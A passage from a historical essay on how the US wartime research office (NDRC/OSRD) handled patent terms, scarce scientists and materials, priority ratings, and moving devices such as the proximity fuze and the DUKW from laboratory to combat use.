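After long negotiations, the NDRC offered a new clause, which became known as the long form. The contractor had to report every invention made under the contract, but it had the first right to patent each one. If it did, it owned the patent, and the government received a permanent, royalty-free licence to make and use the invention for military and national defence purposes. If the contractor chose not to apply, the government could take the patent and give the contractor a free licence in return.

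For example, if a radio company invented a better vacuum tube under a long-form contract, it could patent the tube, sell it in civilian radios and charge other manufacturers to use it. The Army could have the tube made for its own sets without paying the company a royalty. A civilian agency might have had to pay, because the NDRC had asked for a licence covering all government uses but failed to get it.

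The office kept the original clause as the short form. It used this form where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training, including in the big university programmes on radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech and submarine detection at Columbia. The CMR also used it, because medical researchers generally disapproved of patenting, but changed the terms in exceptional cases to attract a company it needed.

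Under the short form, a government contracting officer decided separately who owned each invention, and could let the contractor keep the rights if the idea had clearly come from its own earlier work. But the contractor had to rely on the officer's judgement, which was what the companies had objected to.

Some of the early uranium contracts used the long form. In the summer of 1942, when it looked as if the research might lead to a bomb, Roosevelt ordered the project's managers to control it through patents as far as possible. Government lawyers then renegotiated the long-form contracts into short-form ones and backdated the new terms to the start of each contract.

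### How much time the bargaining took

The dispute must have delayed some industrial research in the NDRC's first year. A letter of intent helped less with patents than with overhead. A company could estimate its heating bill after the research was finished, but if it started work before agreeing who would own the results, it might lose the rights to a valuable invention. A cautious company lawyer would have had good reason to insist on settling the patent clause first.

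The surviving correspondence suggests that patent clauses took a long time to settle. Owens cites letters about them from October 1940, February 1941 and February 1942, and General Motors was still corresponding with the office about patents in June 1943. Owens thinks the most serious dispute may have been with Raytheon, an electronics company. According to the Manhattan District history, contract negotiations on the atomic project also took a great deal of time, particularly because many contractors already had their own patent policies.

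These dates show how long the legal work took, not how long the scientists waited. The chemistry programme was under way at universities by September 1940, and the Radiation Laboratory, which used the short form, started that autumn. The delay probably affected mainly companies, and mainly before the long form was available. After that, a company that accepted the standard wording had little left to negotiate.

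Bush might have saved those months by offering the long form at once, but he could not have known in July 1940 how many companies would refuse the original clause. Giving every contractor first claim to its inventions would also have been a large concession to make without trying for better terms. Holding out for the original clause would probably have taken longer than negotiating did, because the office would have had to find other laboratories with the same expertise or train new ones.

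The atomic project went furthest in leaving the terms until later. Its patent lawyers accepted compromises because the main aim was "to get the answer" quickly, and they worked on ownership while the research continued. In December 1946, sixteen months after the bombing of Hiroshima, they were still renegotiating some of the old long-form contracts.

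## How did its laboratories get scarce scientists and materials?

A contract paid a laboratory's costs, but the laboratory also needed physicists, machinists, vacuum tubes and copper wire, and by 1942 other war programmes needed them too. Baxter writes that money never limited the NDRC's work, but in the long run manpower did. Bush had little control over people or materials. Local draft boards decided which young men went into the Army. From January 1942, the War Production Board allocated scarce materials and industrial capacity, and decided whose orders a factory filled first.

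### Finding the scientists

The 1940 laboratory survey that the staff called "the Bible" was a guide to institutions. Conant had asked universities to list only the fields in which they were "exceptionally qualified", and to describe any current research that might have a military use. A section could use the replies to find a campus with a strong organic chemistry group, but they were less help in finding one person with an unusual skill, who might work somewhere Conant hadn't written to.

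The same summer, the government started the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel. It sent questionnaires to scientists and engineers and put the answers on punched cards, so that clerks could find everyone with, say, experience in acoustics. Bush's office probably needed the Roster least at the beginning, when it could still hire through acquaintances. The leading physicists already knew one another, and Bush had recruited his own committee by telephone.

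The laboratories quickly ran short of physicists. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, roughly three-quarters of the country's leading physicists and about half of its leading chemists had taken up war research. These proportions cover only the most eminent people in each field, not the whole profession. The proportion of chemists may have been lower partly because the NDRC expected industry to be busy producing weapons, so at first it avoided asking too much of industrial scientists and relied mainly on universities.

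A laboratory that wanted to grow after 1941 mostly had to move people from other institutions, retrain them from other fields, or hire people too young to be well known. The NDRC had hoped to leave scientists at their own universities, but radar and rocket teams needed airfields and firing ranges, and the chemists found they made faster progress when people with different skills worked in the same building. By 1945 the Radiation Laboratory had staff from 69 academic institutions. The Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard had a director from Stanford and more staff from Californian institutions than from Harvard.

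Retraining scientists could work surprisingly well. Mathematicians and biologists learned about gun aiming and bombing. Werner Bachmann, a chemist at the University of Michigan, said his heart sank when Conant and a colleague asked him to work on explosives, which he knew little about. Within a year he developed a new manufacturing process that, by Baxter's account, saved the government more than $100 million.

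The laboratories' gain came partly at the expense of university teaching. Universities that released staff to them had to search the country for replacements while the Army and Navy filled their classrooms with trainees.

### Keeping them out of the draft

Congress created the Selective Service System in September 1940 to run the draft through about 6,500 local boards. By Pearl Harbor the boards had registered 17 million men aged 21 to 35 and drafted more than a million. A year later they had almost 30 million men aged 18 to 45 on their lists and had drafted more than 5 million, according to *Mobilizing Labor*, a history of the wartime manpower agencies.

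A laboratory that needed to keep a man asked for an occupational deferment, which postponed his military service because his civilian job was essential. The laboratory filled in Form 42A for his local draft board, explaining what he did and why it could not replace him. The board could defer him for a limited period, after which the laboratory had to ask again.

If the board refused, the laboratory could appeal. *Deferment of A.S.T.P. Teachers* (1943), instructions for colleges that taught soldiers under an Army training programme, describes the process. The college had ten days to appeal to an area or district board. If necessary, it could then ask the State Director of Selective Service for an appeal to the President. Colleges were also instructed to try every means of replacing the teacher, such as retraining someone from a related subject or bringing back someone who had left the profession.

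This procedure suited a shell factory better than a secret laboratory, which could not tell the board that a physicist was working on a fuze. The board might also be far away, because a man normally stayed registered where he had first signed up. A laboratory with staff from 69 institutions had to persuade boards all over the country, many of which had presumably never heard of it.

The national draft headquarters could advise local draft boards but had trouble directing them. In March 1941 it recommended that boards consider how long a student had been on his course, how well he was doing and whether he was likely to find work in the field. The board still had full power to decide, as The Harvard Crimson reported to students that spring. Even in 1942, according to *Mobilizing Labor*, the headquarters did not effectively control the boards.

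The OSRD's Scientific Personnel Office handled draft problems for the contractors. It could vouch for the importance of a man's work and help a laboratory prepare its request for deferment or its appeal. But it could not grant a deferment itself, and secrecy limited what it could tell the draft board.

By 1943, as a further safeguard, the United States Employment Service, which ran the public job centres, could check whether a man due for the draft was needed in his job or in another one. It could also refer scientists' cases to the National Roster. If it missed a fixed deadline, or could not place the man in the new job, the draft board could draft him.

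Before December 1942, laboratories could also lose people without any board's involvement, because even the most essential civilian could volunteer for military service whenever he liked. A laboratory could not use an appeal to keep a physicist who wanted to go, and the Navy in particular opposed any restriction on volunteering. On 5 December Roosevelt ended voluntary enlistment and put Selective Service under the War Manpower Commission, which he had created that April to coordinate the supply of labour.

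The military's demand for men put increasing pressure on the laboratories. In 1942 the Army and Navy planned to reach a strength of 10.8 million men. Officials at the Commission and the War Production Board doubted that this would leave enough civilians to equip such a force, but the service chiefs kept to their figure and Roosevelt approved it. By early 1944 the services most wanted fit young men. The Selective Service System's *Local Board Memorandum No. 115 and Local Board Memorandum No. 115B* (1944) set a new policy on deferring men aged 18 to 21, which took effect that February. The policy threatened students and technicians more than established scientists, who were mostly older. But the laboratories had hired most of the well-known scientists years before, and now depended heavily on younger staff.

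The draft probably harmed the laboratories more by taking people who already knew the work than by limiting growth, since the Radiation Laboratory still reached a staff of nearly 4,000. When a laboratory lost a trained man, it also lost the months it had spent training him, and his replacement had to wait for security clearance before starting.

This was difficult partly because scientists became scarce long before workers in general did. About 4 million Americans were unemployed in December 1941, and *Mobilizing Labor* dates the first acute shortages of industrial workers to 1943, in only a few areas. A board in a town with men looking for work had little reason to think any one employee was irreplaceable. Skilled metalworkers, whom laboratories needed to build apparatus, were an exception, because they were scarce in many places by the autumn of 1940.

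### How preference ratings worked

On 28 June 1940, the day after the NDRC was legally created, an act of Congress allowed the President to put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. This led to a system of preference ratings, which determined whose orders for scarce materials suppliers filled first. The buyer put the rating on the purchase order, and the manufacturer had to accept the order and schedule it according to its rating. The highest rating was AAA, followed by AA-1, AA-2, AA-2X, AA-3 and lower grades. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, which coordinated the two services' buying, assigned ratings to their contracts.

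Suppose a factory could make ten transformers a week and had three customers, each waiting for ten at AA-3. If a fourth customer ordered ten at AA-1, the factory would make those first, and each of the other three would wait an extra week, because the higher rating would not increase the factory's output.

Research contractors, like everyone else, needed a priority rating to buy scarce materials. Pauling, for example, needed a priority certificate to buy supplies for the new oxygen meter.

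The War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943), a monthly guide to its rules and forms, describes the paperwork as of that June. A buyer could apply for a rating on Form PD-1A at the nearest field office. The Board's regional offices could approve most requests of up to $500, and larger ones went elsewhere. The military services used another certificate, PD-3A, and from mid-May most of these no longer needed a Board official's signature.

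The exceptions were machine tools and capital equipment, and the Board classed research apparatus as capital equipment, along with fire-fighting gear and snow-clearing machinery. The change therefore sped up ordinary military purchases but did little for purchases of laboratory instruments. If Pauling's certificate was of this type, he would still have needed the extra signature for any apparatus he bought with it in the summer of 1943.

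Once a laboratory had its rating, it could place the order and ask for a delivery date. If the date was too late, it could try to get a higher rating for the item, look for a substitute, or try to borrow the item from another laboratory.

The Board could also make a material easier to get by stopping other people from using it. In January 1943 it banned the sale and purchase of uranium for decorating glass or making glassware, pottery and tiles. The guide lists the ban among dozens of similar orders on materials such as balsa, talc and horsehair, with nothing to suggest that uranium had special military importance.

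### Why the ratings inflated

A high priority rating helps only while most other orders have a lower one. In early 1943 the atomic project wanted $5 million of urgent equipment from General Electric. According to the Manhattan District history's volume on priorities, it found that 80 per cent of the company's orders were already rated AA-1. An AA-3 order would have waited behind nearly all of the company's orders, and even an AA-1 order would have had no priority over most of them.

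The same volume refers to a "gradual inflation of priorities" during the war. Buyers had an incentive to ask for higher grades, because the resulting delays fell on other customers. When one programme moved up, the rest had to ask for a higher grade just to keep their places. Officials could refuse, but most of the requests probably came from people with good reason to think their work was urgent.

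By the spring of 1944 the top priority rating, AAA, was becoming less useful in some factories because too many orders carried it. Thordarson Electric, a Chicago company that made transformers and other electrical parts, had more than 100 AAA orders from various branches of the atomic project. Each contractor and area officer told the company that his job was the most important in the war. The managers were confused, and the War Production Board's radio and radar staff, to whom they reported, knew nothing about the orders. Since the competing orders all had the same rating, someone had to decide which came first, and atomic project officers eventually scheduled almost all of the factory's production for about a year.

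The Board had tried to limit this kind of disruption. From February 1943 it froze the production schedules for some critical products so that new high-rated orders could not disrupt them. For urgent programmes, the Board overrode frozen schedules by issuing directives, which were written instructions to a particular manufacturer to move an order forward or divert goods to another customer. Over the next two and a half years it issued several thousand directives for the atomic project alone.

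### What the Controlled Materials Plan changed

For steel, copper and aluminium, the Board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan. Every quarter, each agency forecast how much of these metals it would need, and the Board divided the expected supply among the agencies. Because each allotment was a quantity of metal rather than a place in the queue, the Board could keep the total within the supply. With ratings, nothing had prevented it from giving too many orders high priority. Agencies could presumably still exaggerate their forecasts.

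Forecasting is hard for a research programme, because nobody knows three months ahead which design will work. The atomic project planned, designed, bought for and built its plants all at once. Its engineers often changed a design mid-quarter and needed much more or less metal than they had forecast. They then asked for an emergency allotment, or handed back the surplus at the end of the quarter. According to the history, the project always got the allotments it needed. In May 1944 the Board simplified this by giving construction projects blanket allotments and dropping much of the detailed accounting.

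The plan probably mattered less to an ordinary OSRD laboratory, which used little steel compared with a shipyard. Its worst shortages were more likely in finished goods such as instruments, vacuum tubes and machine tools. The Board did not allot these quarterly under the plan, so the laboratory still depended on its rating and the manufacturer's schedule to get them.

### The uranium project's climb through the ratings

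The Manhattan District was the Army organisation that built the plants for the atomic bomb. Its records show most fully how a programme could move up the priority system, though it was far from typical of the OSRD's work. A June 1942 report, which Roosevelt approved, recommended giving the highest priority to whichever uranium plant looked most promising and would do the least harm to other urgent programmes. At first, however, the project's official ratings were much lower.

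| Date | What the project obtained |
|---|---|
| 23 July 1942 | AA-3 for the project as a whole |
| 26 September 1942 | Authority to give single items an AAA rating |
| 12 February 1943 | Authority to give single items an AA-1 or AA-2X rating |
| 16 March 1943 | A high urgency standing for machine tools |
| 22 March 1943 | AA-2X for the project as a whole |
| June 1943 | Freedom to rate machine tools and capital equipment without the Board's prior approval |
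| 1 July 1944 | AA-1 for the project as a whole |

AA-3 was the normal priority rating for war construction in 1942. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber, and did not allow them for construction. The low rating was also useful to the Army, because a higher one would have drawn attention to the Manhattan Project. When the project as a whole moved up to AA-2X and then AA-1, other construction projects were moving up too, so the higher ratings mostly kept it level with them.

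The September 1942 authority made much more difference. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, asked for a way to get critical items that could not be obtained in time with an AA-3 rating. The War Production Board wanted a detailed justification for every AAA rating, which would have meant revealing what the project was for. Instead, the Board agreed to let one officer in the project's Washington office issue the ratings himself, as long as he reported each one within 24 hours. According to the history, no one else in the war had this power.

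The project used it often. Between October 1942 and March 1946 it issued AAA certificates for more than $77 million of goods. Over five months in the winter of 1944–45, it accounted for 41 per cent of the value of all AAA orders:

| Buyer, October 1944 to February 1945 | AAA orders | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Atomic project | $9 million | 41% |
| Rest of the Army | $5 million | 23% |
| Navy, merchant shipping and all others | $8 million | 36% |

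The project also got decisions faster. In April 1943 its Washington staff opened an office next door to the Board's Special Ratings Division, which usually approved their requests for directives within a few hours. But this took a lot of people. Seventeen area offices had someone assigned to priorities work at one time or another, and Army officers regularly visited factories to check on deliveries. A university laboratory with a small OSRD contract could hardly have done the same.

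Secrecy sometimes worked against the project. In the winter of 1944–45, extreme cold caused a shortage of natural gas in the Midwest, and the Board ranked factories to decide which to cut off first. The officials responsible ranked several of the project's suppliers too low because they did not know what those factories were making. The project's staff had to discover the error themselves and arrange inspections before the Board corrected the rankings.

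A high rating could not supply skilled workers either. Allis-Chalmers, a machinery company, was badly behind on blowers for the project's gas diffusion plant, which separated the type of uranium needed for a bomb. In April 1944 the project gave the company AAA ratings for $2.5 million of blowers. By July the company was clearly still going to miss its schedule. The Board issued a directive to put the work ahead of everything else, but production remained too slow. In August another directive moved about 300 machinists from the company's main factory to the one that made the blowers.

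### Who waited instead

According to the project's history, last-minute purchases tended to upset production in various factories and delay other important programmes, and both the War Production Board and the Army's supply command kept complaining about it. In January 1944, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the Board that the project's needs had not been large enough to interfere seriously with other important programmes, but he was asking for more help and so had a reason to play down the disruption.

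Some of the people who had to wait can be identified. The project reserved about 95 per cent of the alloy-steel machining capacity at Duriron, an Ohio valve maker, where it competed with programmes for aviation fuel, ammunition chemicals and tyre cord. It also took an essential piece of factory equipment that was about to be shipped to Russia, but supplied a replacement before the Russians were ready to ship it. The machinists who moved to the blower factory at Allis-Chalmers left other work behind. Thordarson's managers reported to the Board's radio and radar staff, so some of the customers who waited there were probably building radar. The project's records do not include the delays to these other customers, so the total time lost cannot be compared with the time gained.

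In these cases, priority spared one programme a delay by delaying another. That could still be the right decision if the other programme could wait, for example because the part would otherwise have sat in a warehouse. A week's delay to the last missing part of a plant can hold up the whole plant. But the War Production Board could not properly compare the effects of such delays when secrecy prevented it from knowing what the atomic project was building.

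Sometimes the project found supplies that nobody was using, so it took less from other war work. It borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury for the coils of its electromagnets, because using copper would have left less for artillery shells. In early 1944, the laboratory at Los Alamos needed seventy machine tools quickly. Manufacturers quoted four to six months, and pushing the order ahead would have hurt other programmes. Project officers learned that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster factory on Long Island, which had hundreds of tools. They stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from taking the ones they wanted, had Army trucks waiting to collect them, and got all seventy. Other buyers wanted some of these tools too, so the project still had to compete for them, but it saved months without delaying any new production.

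During the war, the project obtained about 4,000 used machine tools in addition to 5,000 new ones. It also gathered 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by buying two, three or four pieces at a time from warehouses. Searching this way took more effort than issuing an AAA certificate, but it disrupted other people's schedules less.

High priority also gave the project's scientists and main contractors less reason to order early, because they knew that theirs was the top-priority job in the country and that someone would find whatever they asked for. Research, construction and production were moving too fast for careful planning anyway. They therefore placed many orders at the last minute, and nearly all of these needed an AAA rating, a directive or some other special treatment. The project's managers responded by telling field officers to order as soon as they knew what they needed, and to request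 high ratings only for items that would otherwise hold up the work.

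## How did a device get from the laboratory to the front?

A laboratory with staff and parts could often build one device that worked for its designers, but the Army or Navy needed thousands that worked for soldiers and sailors who had never seen one. Gross and Sampat quote Bush's list of the stages in between, and each stage tended to have its own problems.

| Step | What people had to do | What typically held them up |
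|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Turn the laboratory model into something a factory could make | The designers knew little about manufacturing, and the manufacturer knew little about the device |
| Trial production | Build enough for a proper test | Suitable companies were busy with other war orders |
| Field test | Try the device in service conditions | Scientists had to borrow ships, aircraft and firing ranges, and officers sometimes ran the tests badly |
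| Quantity production | Make it by the thousand | Quality fell on the assembly line, and parts came from many subcontractors |
| Training | Teach crews to operate and maintain it | Devices arrived without manuals or instructors |
| Use | Work out tactics and fit the device into operations | Commanders gave up after one failure, or expected too much after one success |

### Handing the design to a factory

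The Radiation Laboratory's staff first expected to give a manufacturer a rough working model and let the company do the rest. This plan failed because few companies had made such equipment, and those that had were fully occupied with other war work. Hundreds of subcontractors also needed specifications, test equipment and sometimes new tools.

The companies began sending their own engineers to the laboratory to learn about a radar set and prepare the drawings. The companies then built and tested prototypes before setting up a production line. In the last years of the war, a manufacturer's engineers often worked on a project from start to finish, so they could learn how a set worked while the scientists were still designing it.

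Bush set up an Engineering and Transition Office to arrange these handovers for the rest of the NDRC. When a device was ready for testing, the office's staff looked for a company to build a trial batch, which might be a single radar set or several thousand rockets. They had to make sure the factory's copies performed as well as the laboratory's version, and that the company could get materials and expand if the test succeeded.

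The headquarters files of this office and its predecessor begin in 1942, according to the American Institute of Physics catalogue entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1939-1950*. The Radiation Laboratory's own Transition Office has files from 1941, so the laboratory was probably dealing with the problem before Washington was.

Laboratories also made small batches themselves. In February 1941, three months after the Radiation Laboratory opened, the Army asked it for experimental sets for its aircraft. The California Institute of Technology ended up making rocket motors by the thousand. These batches got equipment to users early, while the designers could still correct its faults, but making them took up scientists' time.

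### Liaison officers and the Navy's own laboratory

The Army or Navy assigned an officer to each project to speed its progress from the first research to large-scale buying. He passed on information, arranged tests and helped scientists find the right office. A newcomer working on aerial gunnery, for example, might not know that one Navy bureau was responsible for gun turrets and another for gunsights.

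These officers kept leaving. Baxter describes a scientist returning to a bureau to find that one of his contacts had gone to sea and another to Europe. Their replacements then had to learn about the project from the beginning. Gross and Sampat say that contacts at several levels of the services helped but never solved the problem. The Army and Navy later sent officers to work in the larger laboratories, where they could follow a device through development and production and then go into the field with it.

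The top had more continuity, with Rear Admiral Julius Furer coordinating the Navy's dealings with the office from December 1941 to May 1945. He later wrote that very few people in the services before the war had any idea what weapons science could offer. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* calls this only a slight exaggeration.

The Naval Research Laboratory was an exception, since it had done much of the early American work on radar. That probably explains its rivalry with the NDRC, which Bush overcame with the help of other Navy offices. He had tried to prevent such rivalry by promising, in his proposal to Roosevelt and his first meetings with the service secretaries, that the committee would add to military research and not replace it. Soon after Pearl Harbor, the laboratory was working with the NDRC on ways to jam enemy radar. Gross and Sampat don't name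 any device that the rivalry held up, so it's hard to say whether it caused much delay.

### The proximity fuze, from first meeting to first combat

In 1940, good antiaircraft gunners fired about 2,500 shells for every plane they brought down. They had to set each shell to burst after a certain time, and small errors in range or timing could make it burst anywhere along a thousand feet of its path. A fuze that detected the plane would make the timing unnecessary.

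The Navy was already interested in the idea. On 12 August 1940 Richard Tolman and his Caltech colleague Charles Lauritsen discussed it with Commander Gilbert Hoover of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's guns and ammunition. The NDRC's first research contract then went to Bush's own Carnegie Institution, and the physicist Merle Tuve led the work as head of Section T.

The radio had to fit into a space about the size of an ice-cream cone. Firing the gun exposed it to about 20,000 times the force of gravity, and the shell then spun at up to 475 turns a second. Most radio tubes available in 1940 failed in large numbers at 10 to 50 times gravity. British scientists had worked on similar fuzes for bombs and rockets, and thought one for shells would be extremely difficult to make.

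Tuve's group started with cheap tests. They dropped miniature tubes from the roof of a three-storey building onto a concrete drive, spun others in centrifuges and fired parts from a homemade gun. The tubes survived better than they expected, and by February 1941 the group had three types that could withstand being fired in a 5-inch shell. On 8 May they fired seven shells over the water at Dahlgren, the Navy's proving ground in Virginia, and heard radio signals from two or possibly three.

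This persuaded the Bureau of Ordnance to ask Section T to give the shell fuze first priority. The section passed its work on bomb and rocket fuzes to another NDRC group at the National Bureau of Standards. In late summer, Section T tested its first complete shell fuzes, many of which went off too early or not at all. It spent the autumn trying to fix them.

In August 1941, with these faults unsolved, Bush suggested that the Navy place production orders. In November the Navy hired the Crosley Corporation to set up a pilot line and prepare for full production. Captain S. R. Shumaker, who ran research at the Bureau of Ordnance, said he would approve large-scale production once half the fuzes made by pilot-plant workers worked in a firing test. On 29 January 1942, 52 per cent worked. The Navy soon committed $80 million to manufacturing. The research had by then cost a little over $1 million.

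A fuze that failed almost half the time was still worth having, because gunners were firing thousands of ordinary shells for each hit. Shumaker had also set the pass mark in advance, which left less to argue about afterwards. The attack on Pearl Harbor, less than eight weeks before the test, must have made the Navy more willing to take the risk.

The factories then had trouble matching the laboratory's quality. Each fuze needed four or five working tubes, so Section T wanted 98 per cent of the tubes to work. If tubes fail independently, all five tubes in a fuze will work about 90 per cent of the time at that standard (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), but only about 59 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of tubes work. When the manufacturer Sylvania moved tube-making to an assembly line, quality fell below the standard and recovered only after a campaign of instruction and inspection.

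In March 1942 Bush put Section T directly under his own office and had Johns Hopkins University manage it. The section moved to a converted garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, and grew from fewer than 100 people that April to over 700 two years later. Tuve now reported to Bush through a naval officer, Commander W. S. Parsons, so the Navy, the main user, was part of the project's management.

Before a ship could test the fuze, its crew needed protection from shells that burst as they left the gun. Tuve wanted no more than one such burst in a million rounds. His staff and contractors developed several safety devices, including a mercury switch that kept the fuze from firing until the shell's spin forced the mercury out of the way.

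On 10 and 11 August 1942, the cruiser *Cleveland* shot down several radio-controlled target planes in Chesapeake Bay with very few shells. By September the factories were making 400 fuzes a day. The Navy collected 5,000 rounds in California and flew samples to Dahlgren every day to check that they still worked. By mid-November 4,500 were on their way across the Pacific, where Admiral William Halsey gave them to the ships most likely to fight soon. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with its second salvo.

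| Interval | Approximate length | What took the time |
|---|---:|---|
| First meeting with the Navy to basic design, August 1940 to May 1941 | 9 months | Research and engineering |
| Basic design to the 52 per cent test, May 1941 to January 1942 | 8 months | Engineering, with up to three months' wait for a pilot production contract |
| Firing test to the *Cleveland* trial, January to August 1942 | 6 months | Safety devices, factory quality and reorganisation |
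| Trial to shipment, August to November 1942 | 3 months | Production and checking |
| Shipment to first success, November 1942 to January 1943 | 7 weeks | Transport and waiting for a target |

The process took just under 29 months, and most of that was engineering. The clearest wait for a decision was between Bush's suggestion in August 1941 and the Crosley contract in November. It delayed the fuze by less than three months, because Section T was still fixing the fuze during that time. Signing the contract before the January test probably saved at least two months of factory preparation. These dates come from Baxter, who ranked the fuze second only to the atomic bomb among the war's scientific achievements, and he may have left out smaller delays.

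### Mass production and the ban on use over land

At peak production, about 300 companies made nearly two million fuzes a month, at $16 to $23 each. Workers spun every tube in a centrifuge at 20,000 times gravity and fired hundreds of thousands of them from guns to check their quality. The first batteries lasted only three or four months in the South Pacific, so engineers developed one that kept its liquid in a glass capsule. Firing the gun broke the capsule and started the battery.

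The Army wanted the fuze mainly for howitzers. A shell that burst above the ground could hit soldiers in trenches, and tests suggested that such bursts would make long-range fire about ten times as effective against them. The Navy began producing fuzes for the American and British armies in November 1943. But the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the two countries' joint operations, allowed the fuzes to be used only over water. They feared that the Germans would recover an unexploded shell, copy the fuze and use it against Allied bombers.

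The chiefs made an exception for defence against the V-1 flying bomb in the summer of 1944. In four weeks, the share of targets destroyed by guns on the English coast rose from 24 to 79 per cent. The guns had also received new radar and a new aiming computer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the fuze. The chiefs agreed to general release of the fuze on 25 October, and howitzer crews first used it on 18 December, during the German offensive in the Ardennes.

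The armies had therefore waited for the fuzes for about 13 months after production began, far longer than anyone had waited for a decision before the fuze was first used. The delay was deliberate, because a German or Japanese copy could have destroyed many bombers, and officials had estimated how quickly either country could make one. German scientists had worked on more than thirty types of proximity fuze without getting one into service. This suggests that they would have been slow to copy it, though a captured example would have helped them.

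### Trials that went wrong

Navy ordnance officers wanted the fuze from the start. Users of other devices were less enthusiastic or did not know how to test them. According to Gross and Sampat, military testers without expert help often invented their own tests, misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions.

The amphibious jeep was one failure. The NDRC began converting the ordinary jeep in the autumn of 1941 at the suggestion of a few Army engineers, but consulted the services too little about how they would use it. The Army ordered thousands and gave the drivers no special training. Some drove into the water without fitting the plugs that sealed the hull, and others tried to cross heavy surf, which the vehicle was not built for. Production stopped after 13,000. Better training would not have fully saved the project, because the jeep was too small to carry much cargo.

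The same NDRC division did better with the DUKW, a truck inside a watertight hull that could carry cargo from a ship across a beach. The Army's supply command thought it already had too many special vehicles. In April 1942 its head, General Brehon Somervell, agreed to one trial model only after Bush gave up three others. General Motors built it in 38 days and the team first tested it in water on 3 June, but the Chief of Engineers saw no need for it. On 24 June two members of the division made their case over lunch to one of Somervell's officers, who telephoned the next morning to order 600.

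The Army's doubts delayed the first order by about three weeks, less time than it had taken to build the truck. The doubts lasted until December, when specially trained crews demonstrated the DUKW to 86 senior officials at Provincetown, Massachusetts. Four days earlier, a DUKW had rescued seven coastguards from a wreck in seas too rough for the Coast Guard's own boats. The demonstration went so well that officials concluded almost anyone could drive a DUKW. The War Department sent 100 DUKWs overseas without trained drivers, and the troops who received them at first called them unseaworthy.

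The division's staff had to go abroad to change their minds. OSRD-supervised schools eventually trained about three-quarters of the 13,000 American soldiers and marines who operated DUKWs.

Sometimes a device passed its tests and still was not used in combat. The Navy accepted several instruments for aiming torpedoes from aircraft, but used them only for training, and its pilots aimed by eye throughout the war. New gun-aiming equipment sometimes reached a ship without instructions, so nobody used it. NDRC psychologists began writing manuals to send with the equipment. They also found that some radar training made operators worse, and helped the Army revise it.

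### Sending the scientists

Since early in the war, scientists had been visiting bases to set up experimental equipment. The services found them useful and tried to keep them, preferably as members of the military. The Radiation Laboratory lost about 100 people this way in its first two years. On 15 October 1943 Bush created the Office of Field Service, under Karl Compton, so that laboratories could lend experts to the forces and get them back.

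The experts wore Army uniforms with a "Scientific Consultant" patch but remained civilians, so they could talk freely to both generals and privates, and nobody could give them routine administrative work. Bush insisted that experts go only to officers who wanted them. Baxter says that officers specially praised 42 of them, or 12 per cent, in letters, which implies that there were about 350 experts in all.

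One of the experts' jobs was to make sure that equipment worked properly the first time, because a commander who needed immediate results might reject it after one failure. After the Azon guided bomb did well against a viaduct on the Brenner Pass, they also had to discourage commanders from using it for tasks it could not do.

The office could act quickly. When the Navy asked for sixteen specialists in radar jamming before the invasion of Normandy, the office had them and their equipment on their way within five days. But the office did not begin until nine months after the *Helena* first used the proximity fuze, and branches of the American radar laboratories were already doing similar work in Britain. The need was greater in the Pacific, but only about sixty scientists were working at the office's Manila branch when Japan surrendered, with another 200 due to follow.

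### What the coordination saved

Better coordination could have brought forward the proximity fuze's first use by less than three months. That figure excludes the time that existing cooperation had already saved. The Bureau of Ordnance provided money, guns, ships and a clear test standard, and Section T might have lost months if it had needed to argue for each of them.

Comparing the two amphibious vehicles suggests that contact with users saved more time by preventing failure than by speeding up individual steps. Without the demonstrations and schools, the Army might have abandoned the DUKW as it did the amphibious jeep, and building the prototype in 38 days would have been of little use. The comparison is imperfect because the DUKW was also a more useful vehicle.

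Bush or Stewart could quickly approve a contract alone, but getting a device to the front took far more people. The fuze needed a laboratory of 700, many of whom worked on testing and factory quality, and the DUKW needed schools on both sides of the Atlantic and in the Pacific. Experts sent to the field were unavailable for research, and division chiefs were often reluctant to release them. Bush nevertheless thought that, as the war went on, the services probably needed scientists more to help them use existing equipment than to develop new weapons.

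## How much of the speed can money, manpower and earlier science explain?

Most of the proximity fuze's 29 months went into engineering, which takes money and people. Perhaps the office was fast simply because it was rich. By 1943 Bush was spending several times what all American universities had spent on research before the war. He also had most of the leading physicists, a radar tube the British had already invented, and a staff who believed the war depended on them. A much worse organisation might have done well with those advantages.

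### Research spending before and during the war

Gross and Sampat (2020) report in *America, Jump-started* that industry and foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie paid for most academic research before the war. Bush (1945) gave national totals for research spending in 1940 in *Science The Endless Frontier*, his report to the President on postwar research. The table compares these totals with his office's spending by fiscal year, which ran from July to June.

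| Who spent it | Period | Research spending |
|---|---|---:|
| Industry and government | 1940 | $309 million |
| Universities and colleges | 1940 | $31 million |
| Research institutes | 1940 | $4.5 million |
| NDRC | 1940–41 | $6.2 million |
| OSRD | 1941–42 | $39.6 million |
| OSRD | 1942–43 | $142.5 million |
| OSRD | 1943–46 | about $348 million over three years |

Spending grew 23-fold between the first year and the third. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

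Money explains the first year less well. The NDRC's $6.2 million was less than 2 per cent of what the country had spent on research in 1940. Yet in that first year the chemists began work on campuses across the country, the Radiation Laboratory opened, and Section T fired its first radio-carrying shells. Starting research was cheap, and large sums mattered more when laboratories had to build and test equipment in quantity.

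The table also leaves out most of the cost of production. The Nuclear Museum puts the Radiation Laboratory's industrial contracts at $1.5 billion, nearly three times the OSRD's total spending, and most of that presumably paid for manufacturing radar sets. Estimates of the laboratory's own budget differ widely, from the museum's $13 million a year to nearly $4 million a month in Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII*. Both could be right for different years, because the laboratory kept growing.

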